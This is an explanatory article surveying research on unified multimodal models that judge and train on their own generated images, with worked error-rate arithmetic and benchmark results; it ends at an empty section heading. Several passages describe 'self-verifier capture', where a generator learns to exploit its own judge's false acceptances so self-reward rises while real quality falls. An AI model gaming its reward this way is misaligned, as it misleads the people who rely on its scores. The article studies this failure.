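# Can a model's own comprehension reliably supervise its generation?

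## What it means for a model to check its own output

A unified multimodal model can both answer questions about images and make images from text, so a developer can show it a picture it has just made and ask whether the picture is right. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which ChatGPT o3 drew a prompt that depends on an unstated physical principle and, when asked about the results, judged its own images to be incorrect. One of the harder prompts in the paper's test set asks for a block of ice at sixty degrees Celsius. Ice melts far below that temperature, so the picture should show water or a block that has largely melted. A model that goes by how ice looks in most photographs will draw a solid cube.

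When a model rejects an image it generated, either the image or the check may be wrong. One correct rejection also doesn't show how many bad images the same check would accept.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, distinguish the two abilities by their output, which is text for understanding and an image for generation. The understanding branch is the path through the model that takes an image and text and returns text. The generation branch takes text, sometimes with an image, and returns an image. The judge is whatever decides if an output is right. A self-judge is the same model that made the output, and an external judge is a separate model.

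### Three designs and what their branches share

*Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field into three families. An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, with each token depending on all the earlier ones. A token is a piece of a word or a code for a small patch of an image. A diffusion model starts from noise or a grid of blanks and refines the whole picture over many steps. MMaDA, a pure diffusion model, also writes its text this way. Hybrid models write text autoregressively and make images by diffusion.

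The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Zhao and colleagues class both Show-o and BAGEL as hybrids, and *DiFuse* (2026) also classes BAGEL as one, but Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, call both models diffusion-based. For self-judging, the label matters less than how many weights (the network's learned numbers) the two branches share.

Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the autoregressive example. It uses one encoder to extract a picture's content for answering questions and another to turn pictures into codes for drawing, chosen from a list of 16,384 (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Janus-Pro*). A 384-by-384-pixel picture becomes 576 codes. Both streams run through one transformer, the large network that does most of the processing, and a separate output layer predicts the image codes. To judge its own picture, Janus-Pro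 therefore reads the finished image through a different encoder from the one whose codes it used to draw it.

*Show-o* (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shares more between its two branches, which in the default version use the same transformer and the same set of 8,192 image codes. The model generates text token by token. To generate an image, it starts with a grid of blanks, predicts every code at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident in, blanks the rest and repeats. This takes about a twentieth of the steps needed to generate the codes one at a time.

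BAGEL, from ByteDance, shares the fewest weights between understanding and generation. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) copied every trainable weight of an existing language model to make two full-size transformers, or "experts". The understanding expert handles text and the image features used for reading pictures, and the generation expert handles only the compressed image data used for drawing. The experts are connected at the attention step of each layer, where every token can draw on information from the others, so they share context but hardly any weights. In a comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, the fully duplicated version learned image generation faster than a version with one common set of weights. Deng and colleagues suggest that training on drawing and reading may push the weights in different directions.

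Whether training a model to generate better images also changes its judge depends on the architecture. In Janus-Pro and Show-o, any training that improves generation by changing the shared transformer also changes the judge. In BAGEL, an update confined to the generation expert would not change the weights that read and judge the image. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what happens in the ChatGPT case, because the company has not disclosed how its image systems work.

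### Four jobs for a self-judge

The easiest way for a model to check its own output is to choose among candidates. Han and colleagues have a model draw ten images for a prompt, ask the same model to score each one 1 or 0 for whether it describes the prompt, and pick the image with the highest probability of a 1. Because only the order within one prompt matters, a model can score its images far too high and still choose well, provided it scores the right ones slightly higher. Show-o is an extreme case. Its understanding branch rejected at most 4.67% of its own images in each of six prompt categories (Han and colleagues call this share the non-unification score). Its yes-or-no verdicts therefore barely distinguish between images, but the underlying probabilities can still rank ten candidates. Ranking doesn't help if all ten images are wrong.

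Guiding a revision takes a different kind of reliability, because the judge has to locate and describe the fault. In *Understanding-in-Generation* (2025), the model first breaks the prompt into subject, setting, attributes such as clothing and colour, and emotional tone. It then checks the image for each of these and turns anything missing or inconsistent into an editing instruction. If the judge detects a fault but attributes it to the wrong object, the edit will change the wrong part of the image. The judge also has to recognise when an image is already right, since a further edit can only keep it right or spoil it. Something similar has reached consumers. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports that the model can "double-check its output".

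Deciding whether to release an output is harder still. The judge has no rival candidates to compare, so it needs a fixed standard that holds across prompts, and no later step catches a bad image it lets through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a safety model, separate from the generator, that inspects each finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested it with prompts written to provoke violations of its content policy, so the results are little evidence of how well it would catch ordinary mismatches between prompt and picture. In the standard mode, the safety model caught 598 of 685 violating images and missed 13%. In the thinking mode, where the system reasons and uses tools while making the image, it caught 357 of 464 and missed 23%. The thinking mode had produced far fewer violations (6.7% of its images against 22.0%). One plausible explanation is that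 a better generator makes fewer errors, but those that remain are harder to catch. If so, a judge's measured error rate may no longer be accurate after the generator improves. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), so even one bad image in every thousand would come to more than 3 million a week.

The most demanding job is to supply training reward. Pan and colleagues show the understanding branch a picture the model has just made and compute how probable it finds the words of the original prompt, given that picture. The reward is that probability averaged over the words, and training changes the generator to raise it. A reward computed from the model's own judgement is called a self-reward. A mistake by the judge affects one image in the other three jobs, but here it affects every later image,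 because training makes any type of wrong picture that scores well more common. The judge therefore has to be right about both the images the generator makes now and those it will make as training raises its score. If the judge and generator share weights, training may also change the judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) uses the term self-verifier capture for the outcome where self-reward rises while independently measured quality falls.

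### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. The two are worth keeping separate because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error the judge is making.

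Suppose a model makes 100 images, of which 60 are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones. It accepts 54 right images and rejects 6. The judge's usefulness then depends on how many of the 40 wrong images it rejects.

| False-acceptance rate | Right images accepted | Wrong images accepted | Share of accepted images that are right | Share of rejected images that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
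| 30% | 54 | 12 | 54 of 66 (82%) | 6 of 34 (18%) |
| 70% | 54 | 28 | 54 of 82 (66%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| 90% | 54 | 36 | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

With a false-acceptance rate of 30%, the filter raises the share of right images from 60% to 82%. At 70%, it raises the share to only 66%, even though the judge accepts right images as often as before. In the bottom row, the judge accepts right and wrong images at the same rate, so the share stays at 60%. The same is true whatever that rate is, so a judge that accepts half of each discards half the images without raising the share.

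A judge that accepts nearly every right image can still be a poor filter if it also accepts most wrong ones. The odds that an accepted image is right equal the odds before filtering, multiplied by the pass rate for right images and divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. Here the starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the judge passes 90% of right images and 30% of wrong ones, the odds rise to 4.5, so 82% of accepted images are right. If it passes 70% of wrong ones instead, the odds rise only to about 1.9, or 66%. If the two pass rates are equal, filtering doesn't change the odds.

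The last column matters for revision. If the model revises every picture its judge rejects, a third of its revisions with the judge in the middle row will be to pictures that did not need revising.

### The tests and training methods

Counting either kind of error requires a separate check of which images are right. Research in this area often uses two tests of whether an image matches its prompt. GenEval uses 553 short prompts about objects, such as "a photo of a red cake and a purple chair", and automated detectors check that the objects are there in the right number, position and colour. The larger version of Janus-Pro scores 0.80 out of 1 overall, but 0.99 on single objects and 0.59 on counting, so an average can hide which tasks a model gets wrong. DPG-Bench uses 1,065 long, dense prompts to test whether a model gets many objects, attributes and relations right at once. The same version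 of Janus-Pro scores 84.19 out of 100 on it. Both tests measure only how well an image matches its prompt, so an ugly image can still score well.

Three training methods also recur. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model a prompt and a good image, then adjust its weights to make that image more likely. If the model selects the good images by judging its own output, it learns to produce the bad images it wrongly accepts, while wrongly rejecting good ones only leaves it with less training data.

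Preference training, usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of images generated for the same prompt, one to prefer and one to avoid. Training raises the probability of the preferred image relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and needs no separate model to score images. Han and colleagues build each pair from the ten candidates, using the image the judge accepted with the most confidence and the one it rejected with the most confidence, so the judge only has to rank these two correctly.

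Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. For each prompt the model makes a group of images, and the judge gives each one a reward R. The method then computes the image's advantage, normalised within the group:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

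Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It limits how far a single update can go and penalizes moving away from a reference model. Four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 give the same advantages. A judge's general generosity therefore cancels out, as it does when choosing among candidates. But a difference of one hundredth, which may be noise, also affects the generator as much as a difference of two tenths. If the judge gives the whole group the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

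### Three positions

The research supports three positions on how far to trust a model to judge its own output. The first, as Pan and colleagues frame it, is that these models are better at comprehension than generation, so the understanding branch can serve as teacher and the generation branch as student. The second is that generation can be stronger than comprehension, as Wang and colleagues found when BAGEL followed instructions better in images than in text, and that the weaker branch would then be judging the stronger one. The third is that a model misses its own errors whichever branch is stronger, because the same gaps that cause errors in an image can also cause errors in the model's judgment of it.

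## The case that comprehension is ahead of generation

Checking a picture against a prompt looks easier than drawing it. To draw a red cake and a purple chair, Janus-Pro has to choose 576 image codes one after another, and a few bad choices around the chair can spoil the result. To check the picture, the same model only has to answer a question about it. Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SRUM* that a model can often judge correctly whether a complex image fits a detailed prompt and still fail to draw such an image.

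Training probably adds to the difference. Developers train both branches largely on captioned images, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. "A dog on a beach" is a fair description of a photograph, but it fits many photographs, so it gives the generator little guidance about which one to produce. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) makes this argument and proposes training the generator on richer image features instead. The understanding branch also has the advantage of answering in text, the form in which the underlying language model acquired most of its knowledge.

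Short captions may hold back comprehension too. *UniMore* (2026) gives the example of BAGEL drawing green broccoli when the prompt asked for pink. When BAGEL captioned a set of images that had detailed reference descriptions, its captions included 57% of the reference facts about objects but only 28% of those about details. A free caption can omit things the model would report if asked, so the 28% doesn't measure how accurately BAGEL would judge an image. It does suggest that both branches are weak on fine detail.

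If a model recognises a good picture more reliably than it draws one, its judgments contain information that the generator isn't using, and nobody has to pay for labels to get it. Jin and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both treat the comprehension and generation branches as teacher and student. In *UniCorn*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare the gap between the two abilities to conduction aphasia, a disorder in which people understand speech but have trouble repeating it. SUDER, which *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) reviews, uses the model's own likelihoods instead of an external reward model. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) reported that supervising generation directly with understanding improves generation across several tasks.

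In *HermesFlow*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure understanding and generation on the same scale. They took captioned images and wrote questions about each one. For the understanding score, the model answered the questions about the original image. For the generation score, it drew a new image from the caption, and GPT-4o answered the same questions about that image. VILA-U, a unified model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.646 on understanding and 0.477 on generation. Janus, the predecessor of Janus-Pro, scored 0.599 and 0.417, while Show-o scored 0.520 and 0.433.

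Part of that gap may come from how GPT-4o graded the generated images. Yang and colleagues told it to be strict about blurred objects and lost detail, and any mistakes it made also count against the generator. Wang and colleagues, who measured the two abilities differently, did not find comprehension ahead of generation in every model. Even if the gap is real, Show-o answered only about half the questions correctly, which is low for a model that is supposed to supervise generation. The test also used existing images, so it doesn't show how well a model judges its own.

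### Measuring the gap on a model's own images

*Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, which Han and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, makes the case in most detail and does test models on their own images. It grew out of *Self-Contradiction as Self-Improvement* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version with some experiments of its own. The paper rests on two measures:

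Non-unification score = images the model's own understanding branch rejects ÷ all images it generated

Weak generation = rejected images that an external judge also rejects ÷ all rejected images

The external judge is Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a much larger model from Alibaba that can interpret images but doesn't generate them. If it agrees with a rejection, Han and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the generator. If it disagrees, they attribute the mismatch to weak understanding.

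They tested six models (EMU3, Show-o, VILA-U, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and BLIP3-o) on nine tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easy prompts name one or two objects, sometimes with colours. The medium ones describe textures, spatial relations or more complex scenes. The hard ones depend on unstated knowledge of physics, chemistry or biology. For example, an iron ball exposed to oxygen for decades should be rusty, and a sweetgum tree in winter should be bare.

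Models rejected between 0% and 58.47% of their own images, with VILA-U rejecting the most. BAGEL and BLIP3-o, two of the stronger models, had larger gaps than Show-o and EMU3. The external judge, Qwen, agreed with more than half of the rejections on most tasks, and with all of them on some. The exception was biology, where Janus-Pro and VILA-U had weak-generation scores near zero, meaning Qwen judged almost every image they rejected to be correct. A model that doesn't know what a sweetgum looks like in winter will have as much trouble checking a picture of one as drawing it.

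Han and colleagues also had people judge the outputs in place of Qwen. The weak-generation scores based on human judgement differed from those based on Qwen's by an average of 1 percentage point on the easy tasks, 8 on the medium ones and 20 on the hard ones. Qwen is therefore a good substitute for a human judge when the prompt names everything that should be visible, but a much poorer one when it doesn't.

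Han and colleagues conclude from these results that the contradiction between the branches comes mainly from weak generation, and that the understanding branch can therefore guide the generator.

### Filtering and retraining

Their method turns the judge's verdicts into training data:

1. The model draws ten images for each training prompt and scores each one 1 or 0.
2. For each prompt, the method picks an accepted image and a rejected one. Prompts that don't yield a usable pair go into a discard pool.
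3. The model then trains either on the accepted images alone (supervised fine-tuning) or on the pairs (DPO). Only the shared language model changes. The image encoders and output layers stay frozen.
4. In an extended version, the partly trained model returns to the discard pool after ten passes through the data, draws and scores those prompts again, and adds any that have become usable.

The method needs a judge that distinguishes between images. Janus-Pro's verdicts initially produced 2,265 training examples, while Show-o's produced 226. Show-o rarely provides a rejected image to pair with an accepted one.

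The table shows results for Janus-Pro after supervised fine-tuning, on prompts from the T2I-CompBench++ benchmark. The generation scores come from the benchmark's own metrics, so the improvement in that column doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own output. The last column concerns the judge and is explained in the next part of this section.

| Task | Generation score | Own images rejected | Changed verdicts that match Qwen's |
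|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 53.2 → 73.4 | 27.3% → 10.9% | 54.6% |
| Texture | 38.6 → 53.9 | 43.3% → 29.7% | 65.2% |
| Spatial relations | 16.8 → 23.7 | 31.0% → 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Shape | 33.5 → 38.6 | 43.0% → 34.0% | 53.9% |
| Complex prompts | 37.7 → 38.6 | 10.3% → 4.3% | 75.0% |
| Non-spatial relations | 31.4 → 31.5 | 2.3% → 1.0% | 75.0% |
| Average | 35.2 → 43.3 | 26.2% → 17.0% | 58.4% |

The largest gains came on the colour task, where generation rose 20 points and rejections fell 16 points. On average, generation rose 8 points and rejections fell 9. Show-o gained less, rising from 49.7 to 52.7 on generation, while its rejections fell from 0.95% to 0.11%. Returning to the discard pool added about another point for Janus-Pro. The gains from fine-tuning were smaller on GenEval, where Janus-Pro rose from 79.4 to 79.9 and Show-o from 70.1 to 71.4.

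The best evidence that the self-judge is useful is a comparison with Qwen, a far larger external judge. Janus-Pro's average generation score rose to 43.3 when it chose its own training images and to 44.8 when Qwen chose them, so its own judgement produced about 84% of the gain that Qwen's did. It is less certain how much of either gain came from good selection, since fine-tuning on any reasonable images for these prompts might have helped. A run on images picked at random from each set of ten would separate the two effects. There is reason for caution about crediting selection, because DPO, which directly uses the contrast between accepted and rejected images, raised Janus-Pro's average by only 0.2 points.

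### Why the judge improved as well

Han and colleagues trained the model only to draw, but its judgement also changed. To measure the change, they compared its verdicts on the original model's images before and after training. The "win rate" is the share of changed verdicts that now match Qwen's. A rate of 50% means that as many verdicts got worse as got better.

Janus-Pro's average win rate was 58%, and about 80% of the improvement came from false acceptances that the retrained judge now rejected. Han and colleagues call the joint gain co-improvement, but it wasn't uniform. On spatial relations, the generator got better while nearly three-quarters of the changed verdicts moved away from Qwen's. Scores on general tests of image understanding changed little, rising 2.4 points on MMMU and falling 0.6 on POPE. Show-o's 100% win rates on shape and spatial relations probably come from a handful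 of images, because its judge rejects so few.

The proposed explanation starts from Bayes' rule. If every prompt is equally likely beforehand, then for any image

log p(prompt | image) = log p(image | prompt) − log p(image) + constant

The left side represents the judge's rating of how well the prompt fits the image, and the first term on the right is how likely the generator is to draw that image for that prompt. One training step therefore changes the judge's rating by the change in that first term, minus the change in how likely the image is across all prompts.

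If training makes the generator less likely to draw a wrong image for its prompt, a judge that used to accept the image will also become less willing to match the two, provided that the image's overall probability doesn't fall just as far. Whether it does depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example shifts the model's output on another. Similar examples usually affect each other more. If the training set contains a prompt very close to the one that went wrong, the step will affect the wrong image's pairing with its own prompt more than its pairings with other prompts. The same kernel term then pushes the generator and the judge in the same direction.

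Han and colleagues found the pattern this account predicts. Corrected false acceptances had a close match among the training prompts, with an average text similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction, well above that for randomly chosen examples. The models had also become less likely to draw the old wrong image. But the researchers used the similarity of prompts and images as a stand-in for the kernel. The derivation also assumes that the judge follows Bayes' rule, whereas a real network computes the two probabilities in separate passes, and they need not be consistent. Han and colleagues retrained only Janus-Pro and Show-o, and there is less reason to expect the effect in BAGEL, whose branches share hardly any weights.

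### What the two scores leave out

These measurements do not establish that the understanding branch is strong enough to teach. Both the non-unification score and the weak-generation score count only the images that the model rejected, so they miss any wrong images it accepted.

Suppose a model draws 100 images and its own judge rejects 40, of which an external judge confirms 32 as wrong. The non-unification score is 40%, and weak generation accounts for 80% of the rejections, so the judge looks good. But if 20 of the 60 accepted images are also wrong, the judge has accepted 20 of the 52 wrong images, a false-acceptance rate of 38%, and rejected 8 of the 48 right ones, or 17%. Most of its mistakes are among the accepted images, whose accuracy neither score measures.

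The two scores would stay the same whatever the number of wrong images among the 60:

| Wrong images among the 60 accepted | False-acceptance rate | Right images before filtering | Right images after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| 20 | 38% | 48% | 67% |
| 48 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row the judge is useless. It accepts 60% of right images and 60% of wrong ones, and its rejections are correct 80% of the time only because 80% of all the images are wrong. A judge can tell right from wrong only if its rejections are correct more often than random rejections would be. This is easiest to establish on tasks where the generator is good. If 29% of the images are wrong and most of the judge's rejections are correct, the judge is picking out wrong images at well above the chance rate, whereas if 80% are wrong, most random rejections would be correct too.

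A judge that accepts every image has a non-unification score of zero, which the earlier version of the paper describes as the ideal for a fully unified model. Show-o comes close to accepting every image. On GenEval's prompts about the relative position of two objects, 28% of its images were correct and its understanding branch rejected 2%. Assuming that both figures describe the same images, Show-o accepted at least 70 of the 72 wrong images in every 100. On prompts that assign colours to two objects, 53% were correct and it rejected none, so it accepted the 47% that were wrong.

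The same arithmetic gives a minimum false-acceptance rate for Janus-Pro, which looks like a much better judge. Even if all its rejections were correct, it must have accepted at least 31% of the wrong images on two-object colour prompts, 80% on position and 94% on counting. These figures rely on GenEval's automated detectors, which also make mistakes, but detector errors would have to be very common for Janus-Pro to be a good judge of counting.

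Co-improvement answers part of the objection. The win rate here covers accepted images as well as rejected ones, and Han and colleagues found that training can correct some of the judge's false acceptances. But the win rate counts only verdicts that changed. If a judge wrongly accepted 50 images, and after training it rejected ten of them and changed no other verdicts, its win rate would be 100% even though it still accepted the other 40. The win rate is also measured on the original model's images, so it doesn't show how the judge handles the retrained generator's mistakes.

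On some GenEval tasks, the models became less accurate after fine-tuning and also rejected fewer of their own images. Janus-Pro's accuracy on the two-object colour prompts fell from 71% to 65%, while its rejections fell from 20% to 13%. The minimum number of wrong images it accepted per hundred therefore rose from 9 to 22, even though its non-unification score had improved. With 100 prompts, a six-point fall in accuracy could be chance. Show-o's fall on counting, from 76% to 61%, is harder to dismiss, and its rejections fell from 2.5% to zero.

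In the earlier version of the paper, Han and colleagues produced the same failure on purpose by fine-tuning a smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, on images that did not match their prompts. Both generation and understanding got worse, but the non-unification score still improved because the two branches had come to agree on worse pictures. This result is also expected from the shared kernel, which moves both branches together in whichever direction the training data pushes them. Han and colleagues advise developers to check the data first, for example with an external model, though relying on one gives up some of the independence that made self-supervision attractive.

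## Training a generator on its own model's judgements

Filtering uses the judge once, to pick the pictures a model will learn from. A developer can also put the judge's scores into the training objective, or train the model on its own written judgements alongside its pictures. If the model comprehends better than it generates, this training should improve the generator on measures that don't involve the judge. Research groups published five such methods between June 2025 and June 2026 and reported gains for all five.

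### Rewarding a picture for making its prompt likely

In GvU, short for Generate via Understanding (March 2026), Pan and colleagues reward the generator when the understanding branch finds the original prompt probable. The exact reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, each conditional on the picture and the tokens before it:

R = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the prompt. Suppose a four-token prompt gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.259, and the reward is its fourth root, 0.71. If the second token names a colour, its probability might drop to 0.1 for a picture that shows the wrong colour, which would lower the reward to 0.50. An ordinary average would fall only from 0.75 to 0.68, so the geometric mean penalises a single missing detail more heavily. Taking the root also stops long prompts from scoring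 lower because they have more tokens.

The reward is not the probability that the picture is right. X-Omni, the model that Pan and colleagues trained, began with an average reward of 0.045, probably because any picture has many reasonable descriptions and the prompt is one of them. Low rewards don't harm training under GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group.

Nine months earlier, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, used nearly the same reward in the method now known as SUDER. Their reward is the average of the logarithms of the token probabilities. This is the logarithm of GvU's reward, so the two methods would rank a set of pictures in the same order if they used the same judge. SUDER also uses generation to train understanding. When the model describes a picture, the description gets a higher reward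 if it makes the picture's image codes more likely.

Pan and colleagues trained X-Omni on 50,000 text prompts using GRPO with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. Their equations use the same parameters for the generator and the judge, so the judge apparently changes during training. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on 5,600 prompts and a separate set of pictures without captions. The model produced eight outputs for each input, and a preference method raised the probability of the highest-scoring output relative to the lowest-scoring one. This worked slightly better than GRPO. Hong and colleagues suspect that the reward is noisy and that using only the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs removes some of the noise.

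X-Omni improved on all three of the generation tests that Pan and colleagues report:

| Test | Before GvU | After GvU |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, position | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| GenEval, assigning colours to two objects | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| DPG-Bench | 84.08 | 85.68 |
| GenEval++ | 0.282 | 0.404 |

These GenEval scores are for prompts as written. When a language model rewrote the prompts first, the overall score rose from 0.74 to 0.84. GenEval++ uses harder prompts with three or more objects, and GPT-4.1 grades the results. The 43% relative gain on GenEval++ was uneven. Scores on prompts that combine position and number rose from 0.150 to 0.525, while scores on plain counting fell from 0.500 to 0.400.

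SUDER raised Janus-Pro's average on T2I-CompBench by 11.7 points, from 39.0 to 50.7, and its GenEval score from 0.79 to 0.84. Most of the T2I-CompBench gain came from the colour, shape and texture categories. Show-o gained about 5 points on average but did not improve on spatial relations.

The evidence that better drawing improves comprehension is weaker. After GvU training, X-Omni scored slightly lower on five of six general tests of image understanding. On a seventh, MMT-Bench, its score rose from 49.76 to 49.92. Pan and colleagues point to five fine-grained subtasks of MMT-Bench that improved by 1.4 to 5.1 points, but the overall score barely changed, so the other subtasks must on average have stayed the same or fallen.

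Hong and colleagues trained each direction separately to see how the two interact. Training only the drawing side gave Janus-Pro the full generation gain and slightly improved its comprehension. Training only the describing side improved comprehension but lowered the colour score from 64 to 53. They also tried two copies of the model, one for drawing and one for understanding, and froze each copy while it scored the other. The separate copies beat the single model at both tasks, so sharing weights gave no advantage here, even though shared weights are what make a unified model attractive as its own teacher.

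### Scoring parts of a picture

Jin and colleagues built SRUM to identify the faulty parts of a picture, which a single likelihood for the whole picture can't do. BAGEL first makes a set of pictures in its "think" mode, reasoning in text before drawing. SAM, a separate segmentation model, then proposes regions that may contain objects. BAGEL's understanding branch names the object in each region and scores it from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality. It also scores the layout of the whole picture, and SRUM rescales that score to between 0 and 1. For one picture of "a microwave hidden by a horse", the layout scored 1.00, the horse 0.95, the microwave 0.50 and the floor 0. BLIP3-o, the other model in the study, can locate objects without SAM.

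The generator then trains on the same pictures. At each step it predicts how to get from noise to the finished picture, and SRUM multiplies its squared error in each region by a weight. Adding the two terms of the training objective together gives

weight = (layout score × region score) + 0.5

The 0.5 comes from a term that anchors the generator to the pictures it started with. In a picture with a perfect layout, a region that scored 0.95 gets a weight of 1.45, a neutral one gets 0.5, and one that scored −0.7 gets −0.2. Only a negative weight pushes the generator away from what it drew, so it still learns from regions that the judge mildly dislikes, but less strongly. If the layout score is 0, every region gets 0.5 regardless of its own score. False acceptances are harmful under this rule because, in a perfect layout, a wrong object that scored 0.95 counts almost three times as much as a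 neutral one.

SRUM works offline, meaning that the frozen judge scores every picture before training starts. GvU and SUDER work online, so they keep producing and scoring new pictures as the generator changes. In offline training, the generator can't learn to produce new pictures that exploit the judge's errors, but the judge also never scores the mistakes that the retrained generator makes.

On T2I-CompBench, with Qwen2.5-VL models as graders, training raised BAGEL's score from 82.18 to 86.55 in standard mode and from 84.46 to 88.37 in think mode. The paper's abstract reports the gain as 82.18 to 88.37, which compares standard mode before training with think mode after training. BLIP3-o improved by 1.1 points.

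### Models that set their own exercises

GvU, SUDER and SRUM all take their prompts from existing collections. UniCorn (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has BAGEL write the prompts as well. BAGEL acted as proposer by writing 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including counting, portraits and text rendering. It then acted as solver, drawing eight pictures for each prompt, and as judge, reasoning through criteria for the category and scoring each picture from 0 to 10. UniCorn dropped the whole group if the best of the eight scored below 7.

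BAGEL then trained on four kinds of example:

- 5,000 in which it draws the best picture from the prompt
- 5,000 captions, in which it sees the best picture and has to recover the prompt
- 3,000 judgements, in which it reproduces its own reasoning and score
- 1,000 reflections, in which it turns a low-scoring picture into the best one for the same prompt

A false acceptance can enter all four tasks and push the generator and the judge towards the same mistake. If a prompt specifies seven frogs, but the picture has six and the judge scores it 9, BAGEL may learn to draw six frogs when asked for seven, to describe six frogs as seven, to give such pictures a 9, and to "correct" other pictures until they look like this one.

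The text examples help preserve the model's comprehension. When Han and colleagues trained BAGEL on the pictures alone, its score on MME, a test of visual perception, fell from 1,685 to 311, and its score on MMMU fell from 52.8 to 23.0. Its score on short prompts from TIIF, an instruction-following test for image generation, still rose from 71.0 to 72.3, so a test of the pictures alone would have missed the problem. UniCorn had already finished its scoring, so the loss of comprehension could not affect the rewards, but a second round would have had no working judge. In SRUM, Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned BAGEL on its own pictures, and its MMMU score fell by only 0.3 points. SRUM updates the generation weights, so the results probably differ because the two groups trained different weights.

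Trained on all four kinds of example, BAGEL kept its comprehension and scored 74.7 on the short TIIF prompts. Its score rose from 50 to 55 on WISE, which tests world knowledge, and from 84.0 to 86.8 on DPG-Bench. The same training raised Janus-Pro's WISE score from 35 to 42. Han and colleagues acknowledge that UniCorn still fails on counting and negation, where they say it is hard to provide effective supervision through self-play.

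*Ask, Solve, Generate* (June 2026) starts from 10,000 unlabelled images instead of prompts. It adds three sets of LoRA weights to a frozen model, one each for a proposer, a solver and a generator. A generation step works like this:

1. The solver captions a source image, and the generator draws three new pictures from the caption.
2. The proposer writes questions about the source image. The solver answers them twice, once for the source image and once for each new picture. Matching answers earn reward, and this part has a weight of 0.65.
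3. The solver captions each new picture. A fixed similarity measure compares that caption with the original one, and the picture with the original caption. This part has a weight of 0.20.
4. A small bonus encourages variety, and a penalty applies when a yes-or-no answer contradicts the expected one.

The solver is also trained. It answers each question under seven differently worded instructions and earns reward for matching its own majority answer. But its answers can be consistent and still wrong. In the paper's diagnostics, disagreement was close to zero both when the solver was consistently right and when it was consistently wrong. The solver's uncertainty over individual answer tokens separated the two cases better, but the method uses that signal to choose questions, not to grade pictures. If the solver counts five dogs as four under every wording, it will give full marks to a picture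 of five dogs when the prompt asked for four.

GenEval scores rose by 3 percentage points for each of three models: BLIP3-o (84% to 87%), BAGEL (82% to 85%) and the autoregressive VARGPT-v1.1 (53% to 56%). BLIP3-o generates images by diffusion and BAGEL by rectified flow, a closely related process, so the training method doesn't depend on one way of generating images. MMMU scores also rose, by 2.2 to 3.5 points. When the researchers trained all of BLIP3-o's weights on the same rewards, it scored below its starting point on both tests, so the method worked partly because most of the model was held fixed.

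### The five designs side by side

| Method | Form of reward | Online or offline | Do the judge's weights move? | Outside help in training | Who scored the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUDER | Log-likelihood of the input given the output, in both directions | Online | Yes | None | T2I-CompBench's standard metrics, GenEval's detectors |
| SRUM | Scores for the layout and for each region | Offline | Not while it scores | SAM, to locate objects for BAGEL | Qwen2.5-VL, plus traditional metrics on T2I-CompBench |
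| UniCorn | Score from 0 to 10, used to select training examples | Offline | Yes, after scoring | None | Qwen2.5-VL on TIIF, the scorers of five other benchmarks |
| GvU | Likelihood of the prompt given the picture | Online | Apparently | None | GenEval's detectors, DPG-Bench's scorer, GPT-4.1 |
| *Ask, Solve, Generate* | Matching answers and matching captions | Online | Yes, through the solver's LoRA weights | A CLIP-style similarity model in some set-ups | GenEval's detectors |

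### How much the self-judge contributes

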